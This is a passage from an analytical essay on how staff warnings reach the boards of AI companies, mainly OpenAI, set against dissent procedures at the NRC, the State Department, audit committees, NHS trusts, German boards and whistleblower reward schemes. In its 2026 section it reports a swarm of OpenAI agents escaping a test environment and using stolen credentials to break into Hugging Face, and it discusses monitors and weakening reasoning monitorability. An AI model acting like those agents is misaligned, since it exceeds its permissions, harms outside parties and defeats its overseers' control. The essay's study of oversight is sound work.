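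In this case, the board knew more than the staff did and would not share it. It may have had good reasons, including legal advice and a duty to protect the people who had talked. But its silence left Altman's supporters as the main source of explanations, and employees had little reason to trust directors they hardly knew over a chief executive they worked with. Fortune (2023) reported that Emmett Shear, the board's choice for interim chief executive, promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. If the directors had hired one before they dismissed Altman, they would have had something to show their staff.

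Altman returned under a deal that replaced most of the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

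That finding is narrow. A board may dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to, and the summary doesn't say which of the memo's accusations were true. WilmerHale also reported to Taylor and Summers, who had not originally hired Altman but had joined the board in the settlement that brought him back. A finding that he should have gone would have undone that settlement. But the review was much more thorough than anything the old board had done, and WilmerHale was open to finding against Altman. Publishing the evidence, with names removed, would have let others judge between these readings.

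According to the summary, Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This weakens the popular account that the board removed him because of a warning about an AI breakthrough. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited a Reuters report of such a warning from OpenAI researchers in a 2024 letter to Altman. The alarm the old board had received was about honesty, though its members may still have thought that dishonesty was dangerous in someone who runs an AI company.

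### Departures and a call for a right to warn

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control future AI more capable than people. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, also left and made her own criticisms.

One grievance was that OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to this research but, according to several reports, the team never got near that share. A director could have checked this in a day by asking for the usage records. It is unclear whether any did, but five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the promise, in a letter released by Sen. Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI had by then disbanded the team. Its board set up the Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike explained his departure. The departures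 may have prompted this, but OpenAI had also just begun training a new model, and the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

Another complaint, about OpenAI's exit agreements, got results within days. The company had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper published the story in Vox and then the documents behind it. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, although his signature was on company documents with similar terms. OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements.

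The exit agreements were no more relevant to safety than the missing computing power, and arguably less. But nobody could dispute the documents, and every employee with shares, however loyal, had a reason to dislike the clause. Dropping it also barely affected OpenAI's plans, whereas giving up a fifth of its computing power would have been a significant sacrifice.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They wanted AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, let staff report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They were asking for changes in procedure and did not raise a specific alarm that a board could check. That August, Senator Grassley, who has long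 worked on whistleblowing, wrote to Altman about a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive (Grassley, 2024). He worried that the agreements might be stopping employees from going to regulators.

### Protest and petition in 2026

In 2025 Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited sums on American elections) that backs candidates who favour the AI industry. The super PAC had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by their leaders to block AI regulation (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

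*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a blog post on 1 June 2026. OpenAI declared publicly that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days later, Brockman, the company's president, wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to donate more "at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

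Staff pressure probably influenced Brockman, since he cited the effect on colleagues. But Leading the Future had expected his second payment by the end of March and had not received it, so something may already have been holding him back before the June messages. The Guardrails Alliance also credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in that explanation. The protest cost Leading the Future less than it might have because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the group $50 million. The money Brockman controlled was his own, so no oversight body had to make a decision.

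Also in July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. It was addressed to government and made no direct demand of the Foundation's board, which had legal power over OpenAI. That makes sense if the signers believed that one company can't slow down while its rivals carry on. The signers also had less leverage than the 730 who signed in 2023. By 2026 OpenAI employed several thousand people, so the signers were a minority, and the company could have survived losing them.

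Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. A single resignation gives trustees a reason to ask what the person knew, but little reason to fear the loss. It also removes the employee best placed to follow the matter up. The main question for the Long-Term Benefit Trust is whether its trustees heard his reasons from him or from the executives he had worked for.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

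The dismissals came after a serious failure at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

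Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by House Democrats, who relied on *The New York Times*. Constantin (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Nothing in that account suggests that the warning reached the Safety and Security Committee.

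The warning looks well founded in hindsight. In October OpenAI replayed the incident through new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But the engineers built those monitors after the break-in, so they knew what to look for, and the replay doesn't show how many harmless test runs the monitors would have stopped. It does show that better monitoring was technically possible, so an overseer who had heard the warning could have made a concrete request.

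OpenAI let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the groups had six days, and that critics thought METR got too little time and access. METR published its findings on 26 August. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the firings on 1 October. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

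#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. In a 9 October statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said it had reached this conclusion after a "thorough investigation". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

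According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. It reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

A company in OpenAI's position has reason to be strict, because its model designs are worth billions of dollars to rivals and interest foreign governments. On 1 September *The Information* had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. *The Free Press Journal* also connects the timing with the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. After such scares, an employer will look closely at staff who talk to outsiders in self-deleting messages. It may also withhold details for legal reasons or to avoid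 repeating the secrets.

#### The researchers' account

The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In their October letter to the company's oversight groups, Korbak and colleagues also deny being the source for *The Information*. They argue they had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor.

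Their explanations differ a good deal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He argues that no earlier case had set the rules for such an investigation and that the company was writing its policies as the work went on.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He says he discussed the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

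OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the executive had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. Messages for both accounts arrived in the same inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never put that accusation to them.

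#### What would settle it

The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Nobody disputes that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared documents with outsiders, or that Wang opened a message not meant for her. Much of the dispute is about what OpenAI allowed. The company cites "clear policies", while the researchers describe norms that were still taking shape. Balesni and his managers could also have disagreed in good faith about whether a document was still sensitive after he had edited it.

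These are unusually checkable questions. An investigator with access to the company could look at:

- the written policies in force on the days when Korbak and Balesni sent material, together with the copies that METR and others received;
- Wang's requests to the IT department and her report to the executive;
- what the directors and executives whom Balesni consulted had told him;
- how OpenAI has treated other employees who shared similar material or used disappearing messages.

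The best test of retaliation would be to compare the researchers' treatment with that of other employees. The stated reason would look like a pretext if colleagues did the same things for commercial partners and kept their jobs, but OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it has fired people unconnected to safety for similar conduct. The company can read the deleted messages as concealment, but many people in the field set messages to delete automatically as a routine precaution. The deletion also removed messages that might have cleared the researchers.

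Whether OpenAI retaliated is also a separate question from whether the three were "whistleblowers", as politicians immediately called them. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that California law protects staff who report to the government, to the police or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups or the press. OpenAI may therefore have had a legal right to fire the three, even if it did so unwisely or for a bad reason.

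#### The letter and the replies

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Of these, the committee has the clearest power over the executives. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI employees who review test results and advise the company's leaders.

The dismissed employees urged OpenAI to place outside auditors in the company, as it had promised, to put in writing how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into their dismissal, so the committee could press for all of these measures without deciding whether the firings were fair.

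The letter also contained a technical warning about what researchers call monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers can read that text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and colleagues warned that this method is becoming less reliable and asked OpenAI and its rivals not to make changes that weaken it further. They quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has called it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Management therefore already accepted the warning's main factual premise, and the committee could use its power over releases to respond.

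October's news coverage contains no public reply from the committee, the Foundation's board or the other two groups. The company replied instead, but only about the dismissals, not about the auditors or monitorability. The overseers' silence is weak evidence that they sided with the executives. Three weeks is a short time for part-time directors, lawyers would advise them to say little while a lawsuit was possible, and boards sometimes act without announcing it. But management investigated, decided the penalty and gave the only public explanation. If the committee took no action, it left the inquiry to management even though the staff concerned had helped outsiders investigate management's own failure.

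The committee would also have to choose carefully who took part in any review. Balesni says he dealt with board members, so some directors may be witnesses. Christiano has the right expertise, but METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. A retired judge or an outside law firm reporting to Kolter would avoid both problems.

#### Congress and the regulators

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October, and the news site TNW reported their letter two days later. They wanted him to promise that OpenAI would not fire people who share safety information, and they wanted the company to maintain a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to the letter, the pause covered training, testing and the use of tools. In eleven sets of questions, they asked what the three had shared and with whom,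 why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

The Democrats gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. Whether it did is unclear, and there was reason to expect little. Rep. Casar had written to the company in August about the Hugging Face incident, and its reply referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside groups' reports, among other documents, according to a follow-up letter from his office. A press release from his office called the unwillingness of OpenAI and Anthropic to provide what he had asked for "deeply concerning". The Democrats were then the minority in the House and could not compel an answer. They also addressed Altman rather than the committee, so even outsiders asking for independent oversight put their questions to the chief executive.

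Other officials had more power. In the week that OpenAI fired the researchers, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry was about the dismissals, but both could still end up examining them, since investigators who want to know why a company missed a warning usually need to interview the people who gave it.

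### Leverage or content

The table leaves out Project Nimbus, where the protesters disrupted offices but brought no wide staff revolt.

| Episode | Addressed to | Content | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Chief executive | Objection of principle | Strong | Google let the contract lapse |
| Sutskever's memos, 2023 | Outside directors | Detailed accusations with screenshots | His own board vote | Board dismissed Altman |
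| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Board | No new facts | Overwhelming | Altman returned |
| Complaints about safety resources, 2024 | Public | Claims that records could confirm | Weak | No known change in resources |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Press | Company documents | Some | OpenAI gave up enforcing them |
| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | AI companies | Proposed rules | Weak | Mixed |
| Warnings about test monitoring, before July 2026 | Executives | Specific safety gap | Weak | Executives put speed first |
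| Brockman's donation, 2026 | President | No new facts | Moderate | He stopped giving |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Government | Policy request | Moderate | No demand on OpenAI's overseers |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Weak | Unclear |
| Dismissed researchers' letter, 2026 | Committee and two other groups | Safety warning and requests | Weak | No public reply in October |

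Eight of these episodes can be counted as successes or failures, at least for now, which leaves out the "right to warn" letter, Pacing the Frontier and Coxon's resignation. In three of the eight (Project Maven, the 2023 staff letter and Brockman's donation), many current employees jointly put pressure on the decision maker, and all three succeeded. Two of the other five also succeeded (the protest about exit agreements and Sutskever's memos), though the memos' success lasted only five days.

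Leverage therefore looks like the better predictor, but the pattern could easily be due to chance. If the five successes were distributed at random among the eight episodes, all three episodes with collective pressure would be successes about 18% of the time. If the exit agreements were counted as a fourth case of leverage, because so many employees had shares at stake, the probability that all four would be successes would be 7%. The pattern is only weak evidence because the result depends so much on how one case is classified.

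The three episodes with collective pressure are also the only ones in which staff told the decision maker nothing new, so the evidence supports the explanation that decision makers prefer petitions without new facts just as well as the explanation that they respond to collective pressure. The demands also differed in how hard they were to meet. A small contract, an unpopular clause and a private donation were easy to give up, whereas slower testing or setting aside a fifth of the computers would have held back the company's main business. Altman's return is the exception, since the directors who agreed to it gave up their authority and most of them also gave up their seats.

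These episodes provide even less evidence about whether oversight bodies favour executives, because staff mostly addressed people outside those bodies. Only Sutskever's memos, the 2023 staff letter and the dismissed researchers' letter went to a board or committee. After the memos, the board acted against the chief executive, and after the staff letter, it gave in to staff who supported him. The researchers' letter had received no known reply by the end of October.

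The public record also depends on who had a reason to disclose information. Sutskever's account came out through Musk's lawsuit, someone passed Brockman's message to a newspaper, and the early warnings about monitoring became news only after the agents had broken into another company. Warnings that a committee quietly acted on are probably missing from this section, as they are from official inquiries. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees could help correct this by publishing each year how many concerns staff brought to them directly, how many of those were checked independently, and how many changed a decision.

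## Procedures that have changed decisions in other fields

Other fields have dealt for longer than AI companies with staff objections that change nothing, and their procedures remove different obstacles. Some require the organisation to respond, some let staff bypass the executives, some give staff a vote on the board, and some pay staff to report to an outside enforcer. Heavy use of a procedure is weak evidence that it works, because many people can use it without ever changing a decision.

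### A duty to answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. An employee who disagrees with one of its established positions can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Under the directive that NRC (2023) issued, a case goes through these steps:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written statement. It sets out the disputed position, the safety significance, the likely consequences of keeping the position, and alternatives. The employee can also suggest reviewers.
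2. A programme manager screens the submission, turning away personal grievances and repeated issues that come with no significant new information.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the employee's list. Members should have no authority over the employee and, where possible, no part in the original position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, then studies records and interviews people. It is not supposed to consider the employee's motives or qualifications.
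5. The panel reports to a senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. The manager can reject its advice but must give a written decision with reasons.
6. The employee can appeal, in most cases to the NRC's top manager.

The procedure requires someone other than the employee's boss to look at the evidence, and it leaves a record. One case file that the NRC released contains seven documents, from the first submission to the appeal decision. But the reviewers usually work for the agency, and the manager who decides often has a stake in the original position. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the agency, also points out in *NRC's Decision Making* that the employee can choose only one panel member, so sympathetic reviewers will not be a majority. This is a smaller defect than it sounds, because a panel packed with the employee's allies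 would have little credibility.

NRC staff filed 28 of these opinions between 2004 and late 2014, and managers issued 24 decisions. NRC (2014) reports those figures but not how many decisions favored the employee, which an outsider would most want to know. The agency doesn't seem to treat that number as the main test. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, found wide agreement among the people he interviewed for the NRC that the agency would keep the procedure even if no dissent ever changed a decision. They valued giving staff a formal hearing.

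Individual dissents can change what the agency does. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, argued from the early 1990s that cracked tubes in steam generators could leak far more in an accident than the agency assumed. In 2001 a subcommittee of outside experts concluded that plants could keep using the disputed repair rules, but that several of his technical points needed more work. The NRC added them to its research plans. This partial success took about ten years. His dissent was also not the only pressure on the agency, because a tube had failed at the Indian Point plant near New York in 2000.

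Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued in 2013 that new findings about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. A review panel disagreed, and the top manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck may have been wrong, but the written reasons at least let other engineers judge that, which staff can't do when a board rejects a warning without giving reasons.

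#### How submitters fared

The NRC surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there in 2014, and nine replied. All nine felt that management had heard them, eight thought they had been treated fairly, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey left out everyone who had quit, and unhappy submitters were probably more likely to quit.

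A study by the NRC's own enforcement office, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), was less favourable. Many people who had used the DPO process or a related one for draft documents believed they had suffered for it, through lower appraisals, reassignment or exclusion from work. The agency redacted the exact numbers because so few people were involved that readers might have identified them. An earlier audit by the inspector general found that several employees' ratings fell right after they objected to a draft, though it could not establish that the objections were the cause.

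Formal complaints were much rarer. The enforcement office found only about five reports of reprisal in three years. Submitters may have exaggerated their treatment, or they may have doubted that a complaint would help, since it could go to the managers they were complaining about. In a 2015 staff survey, about a third of employees thought that using these processes harmed careers, and about half did not know. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that Senator Edward Markey's staff was hearing from a growing number of NRC whistleblowers.

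The share of NRC employees who considered it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but barely changed after 2009. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* calls the 2015 figures unacceptable, noting that the NRC had taken tough action against nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers were afraid to raise concerns.

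#### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to policy without going through their ambassador. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State, receives each message, circulates it to senior officials and prepares a reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. Department rules forbid retaliation.

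Dissent messages from American officials have seldom changed policy. In April 1971, 20 officials in Dhaka protested against their government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept supporting Pakistan, and his administration removed Archer Blood, the consul general who had endorsed the protest, from his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama didn't change his policy. In 2017, about 1,000 officials signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his spokesman said they could "get with the program" or go.

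A message from the embassy in Kabul may have had more effect. On 13 July 2021, 23 officials warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and called for a faster evacuation. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said he read the message and replied. Flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States began at the end of July, but the White House had announced them on 14 July, so the planning must have started before the message arrived.

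The historian Hannah Gurman argues in *The Dissent Papers* (2012) that the department set up the channel largely to contain dissent and prevent leaks. Even a sincere reply could achieve little in most of these cases, because the diplomats were disputing a choice the president had made knowingly. An NRC panel can recalculate a leak rate and report to a manager who has authority over the matter, but the planning staff have no similar way to resolve a diplomat's objection to a war.

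A dissent channel also conveys only the concerns people are willing to raise through it. *Stifling Dissent*, by the US government watchdog POGO, describes diplomats and military officials who confided profound doubts about the war in Afghanistan to government interviewers. The public learned of those interviews only in 2019, when the *Washington Post* published them.

### A route around executives

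The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving and handling complaints about accounting. Each company can decide how complaints reach the committee, although people often describe the law as requiring them to go there directly. A hotline firm or the company's lawyers usually sort the reports first. The same section lets the committee hire its own advisers at the company's expense, which matters at least as much because directors can then check a complaint without asking the executives for help.

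Two frauds that came to light before the Act show why it matters who handles a complaint. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, took her concerns about its accounts to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. He gave the inquiry to a law firm that had worked on some of the transactions, and the company and the firm agreed that the firm would not second-guess the accounting. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

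In June 2002, Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer of the telecommunications company WorldCom, asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone an audit that was close to exposing a fraud. Cooper went to Max Bobbitt, the audit committee's chair. About two weeks later, the company dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of expenses.

The comparison is imperfect because Cooper had accounting entries that others could check, and she ran a department whose job was to find such problems. WorldCom's long-serving chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had also resigned in April, so the directors had less reason to defend their past choice. Still, Sullivan could have delayed her inquiry if she had needed his permission to continue.

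Evidence from larger groups of companies is weaker than these cases suggest. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits. This is consistent with reports leading to corrections, but the finding concerns reporting systems as a whole, so it can't show how much the audit committee contributed. Audit committee members in the experiment gave too little attention to anonymous allegations, which suggests that directors can receive a complaint and still not pursue it.

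#### Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

After deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital, a 2015 review by the barrister Sir Robert Francis recommended that every trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) appoint someone to help staff raise concerns. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and other services, have had to appoint these Freedom to Speak Up Guardians since October 2016. A guardian listens to the employee, agrees with them how to take the concern forward, follows up with managers, and can go to the chief executive or the board. The guardian works for the trust and cannot give orders.

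Guardians handled more than 32,000 cases in 2023/24, up from about 20,000 two years earlier. Just under a fifth involved patient safety or the quality of care, and many of the others concerned colleagues' behaviour. The growth suggests that staff increasingly know and trust the guardians, though a rise in problems at work could also have contributed.

Results from the annual NHS Staff Survey are less encouraging. In 2024, about 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern, roughly the same share as in 2021. So guardians' caseloads grew by more than half with no visible change in staff confidence that concerns would be addressed. But most staff have never taken a case to a guardian, and their answers may reflect pay disputes or waiting lists as much as the procedure. A fairer measure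 would follow individual safety concerns to see what the trust changed.

*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental health trusts in England* (Jones et al., 2022) found large differences in how much time and support trusts gave their guardians. A guardian who has only a few hours a week for the role, and otherwise works for the managers she may have to challenge, can pass on a concern but will struggle to pursue it. In 2025 the government announced that it would close the national office that supports and trains guardians but keep the local posts.

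### A seat and a vote

German law lets staff at large companies elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the members of the management board that runs the business. Staff elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, however, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote to break ties.

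Employee representatives therefore can't normally win alone. On a board of nine with three employee seats, they need two of the six shareholder representatives to reach a majority. But they hear what the other directors hear, and German company law lets any single member require the management board to report to the whole supervisory board on a matter. This directly remedies information asymmetry, because every director receives the report even if the others would never have asked for it.

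*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a change in German law to measure the effects of giving workers seats on supervisory boards. In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to give workers one-third of these seats, but kept the requirement for most existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change were otherwise similar, so later differences between them probably came from the seats. The paper also compares limited liability companies founded before and after the change, which the reform did not affect, to check whether something else had changed in 1994.

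Companies with employee representatives did not pay higher wages or give workers a larger share of the income. The study also found no fall in investment. If anything, companies with employee directors invested more, although many economists had expected investors to hold back for fear that workers would capture the returns. One possible reason is that representatives favour long-term spending, which protects jobs, but the study measured results and could not observe what directors said to each other.

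Studies of other Nordic and German arrangements have found similarly modest effects. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer) examined a 1991 law that gave employees of larger Finnish companies a right to representation, either on the board or in an advisory group. Productivity and company survival rose slightly, while the quit rate did not change. In Norway, Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that workers in companies with employee directors earned more, but that company size and union membership explained the difference.

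This research is stronger than any available on the NRC or the NHS, but it concerns investment and wages. None of the studies measured whether boards with employee members acted on more safety warnings. The employee representatives may not always want to hear such warnings, because they answer to the whole workforce, and an engineer who wants to halt production threatens her colleagues' jobs as well as the executives' plans.

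Executives can also capture employee representatives. At Volkswagen, managers secretly paid Klaus Volkert, the head of the works council and a member of the supervisory board, about €2 million in bonuses and let him take luxury trips at the company's expense. This gave him a reason to side with those managers if an employee complained about them. A court sentenced him to prison in 2008.

### Outside enforcement and reward

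Other procedures are meant to make ignoring the employee expensive, not to persuade the board. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the US government can sue on the government's behalf (a *qui tam* suit). The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A losing company owes up to three times the government's loss. The whistleblower gets 15% to 25% of the money if the department joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. For a fraud of $10 million, a full award of $30 million would bring the whistleblower at least $4.5 million.

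Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 to cover breaches of securities law. The SEC alone decides whether to bring a case. If a whistleblower's original information helps it win more than $1 million in penalties, it pays the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied court rulings that increased the financial incentive to bring False Claims Act suits. Afterwards, employees filed more suits, and the government spent longer investigating them. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and companies settled a larger share. Both shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted speculative claims, so the rewards had brought out information that changed what the government did.

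Berger and Lee (2022) examined in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* whether executives behaved differently after the SEC programme began. Some companies were already exposed to whistleblower suits under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the new programme changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the others became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. Other changes after the financial crisis could have affected the two groups differently, but the comparison rules out explanations that affected all companies equally.

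A third study, Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), examined companies whose employees had filed complaints of retaliation with the US Labor Department. After the complaints, the companies became less likely to misreport their finances, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Wilde compared them with similar companies that had faced no complaint, because companies might also improve after a bad period without one.

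None of this shows that boards paid more attention to staff, since executives may have avoided fraud because they feared the SEC. Rewards also depend on a breach of law that leads to a large penalty, so an engineer who says that a legal product is too dangerous is usually ineligible.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below reflects only how well researchers have shown that a procedure changes decisions. A procedure could rank low because it fails or because nobody has tested it properly.

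| Rank | Procedure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards and outside enforcement | More successful cases and less fraud after the incentives changed | Covers lawbreaking, seldom safety judgements |
| 2 | Employee seats on boards | Comparison of similar companies on either side of a legal change | Measured investment and wages, not warnings |
| 3 | Complaints to audit committees | Fewer lawsuits where staff report more, and cases such as WorldCom | Can't separate the committee's effect |
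| 4 | NRC dissent procedure | Documented cases and submitters' own accounts | No reliable share of dissents that changed a decision |
| 5 | NHS guardians | Rising use | Staff confidence in action has not risen |
| 6 | Dissent Channel | Replies, and possibly the Kabul message | Most of the well-known messages changed nothing |

The second and third places are debatable. The German study has a much better design than the research on hotlines, but a reader who cares only about warnings could reasonably rank audit committees higher. The NRC procedure might also deserve a higher place than its evidence supports, because it is the only one of the six that guarantees a technical review of a warning about something that has not yet happened. Changing even a small share of decisions could matter a great deal if they concern reactors.

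### What the procedures cost

A full DPO case could take most of a year. The NRC's 2023 targets allowed 135 business days for a decision, 15 to file an appeal and 77 to settle it, or about 45 weeks in total, and the agency did not always meet those targets. Some decisions can't wait that long. After a backup generator failed at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in December 2016, the NRC let the reactor run for up to 62 days during the repair, and staff formally objected. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' timeline, the panel reported on 5 June 2017 and the final decision came on 28 June, long after the 62 days had ended.

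In Harrison's review, submitters worried mostly about whether the process worked, while decision-makers worried mostly about the hours it took. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended making the response proportionate to the safety issue and adding ways to resolve disputes earlier. In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO) to between 11 and 21 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff reviewing a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish, and that a new screening tool will rank each dissent by its importance for safety.

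Assigning people full time is a sensible way to save months. The screening is riskier, because the employee and the agency often disagree about how important the problem is. Hopenfeld's case was about whether a leak would be small or large, and a tool built on the agency's assumptions might have ranked it low. The NRC had tried the new process on only two cases, both objections to draft documents, and they took 7.5 days on average. Having outside engineers check a random sample of low-ranked dissents would show whether the tool was missing serious ones.

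Delay isn't always a reason to restrict dissent. The two NRC procedures together handle at most about ten cases a year, out of thousands of decisions, so even slow reviews delay very little of the agency's work.

#### Weak and strategic complaints

Rewards and protection both give people reasons to make false reports, as the Hamburg experiment found for protection. Too many reports can be a problem even when nobody is lying. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An enforcement agency can set such tips aside quickly, but a board might start ignoring everything sent to the same inbox.

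The NRC's rules discourage weak dissents with a few simple requirements. Employees have to state the position they dispute and propose an alternative, and they can't reopen a settled issue without significant new information. An employee with a real technical objection can meet these requirements in an afternoon, which is harder for someone who mainly wants to annoy a manager.

Rewards may also lead staff to skip the internal channel, leaving a well-meaning board no chance to fix the problem. The SEC tries to prevent this by treating a tip as if it arrived the day the employee first reported internally, if the employee contacts the SEC within 120 days. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the 2010 law's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports only to her board therefore gives up some protection.

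#### Leaks and written records

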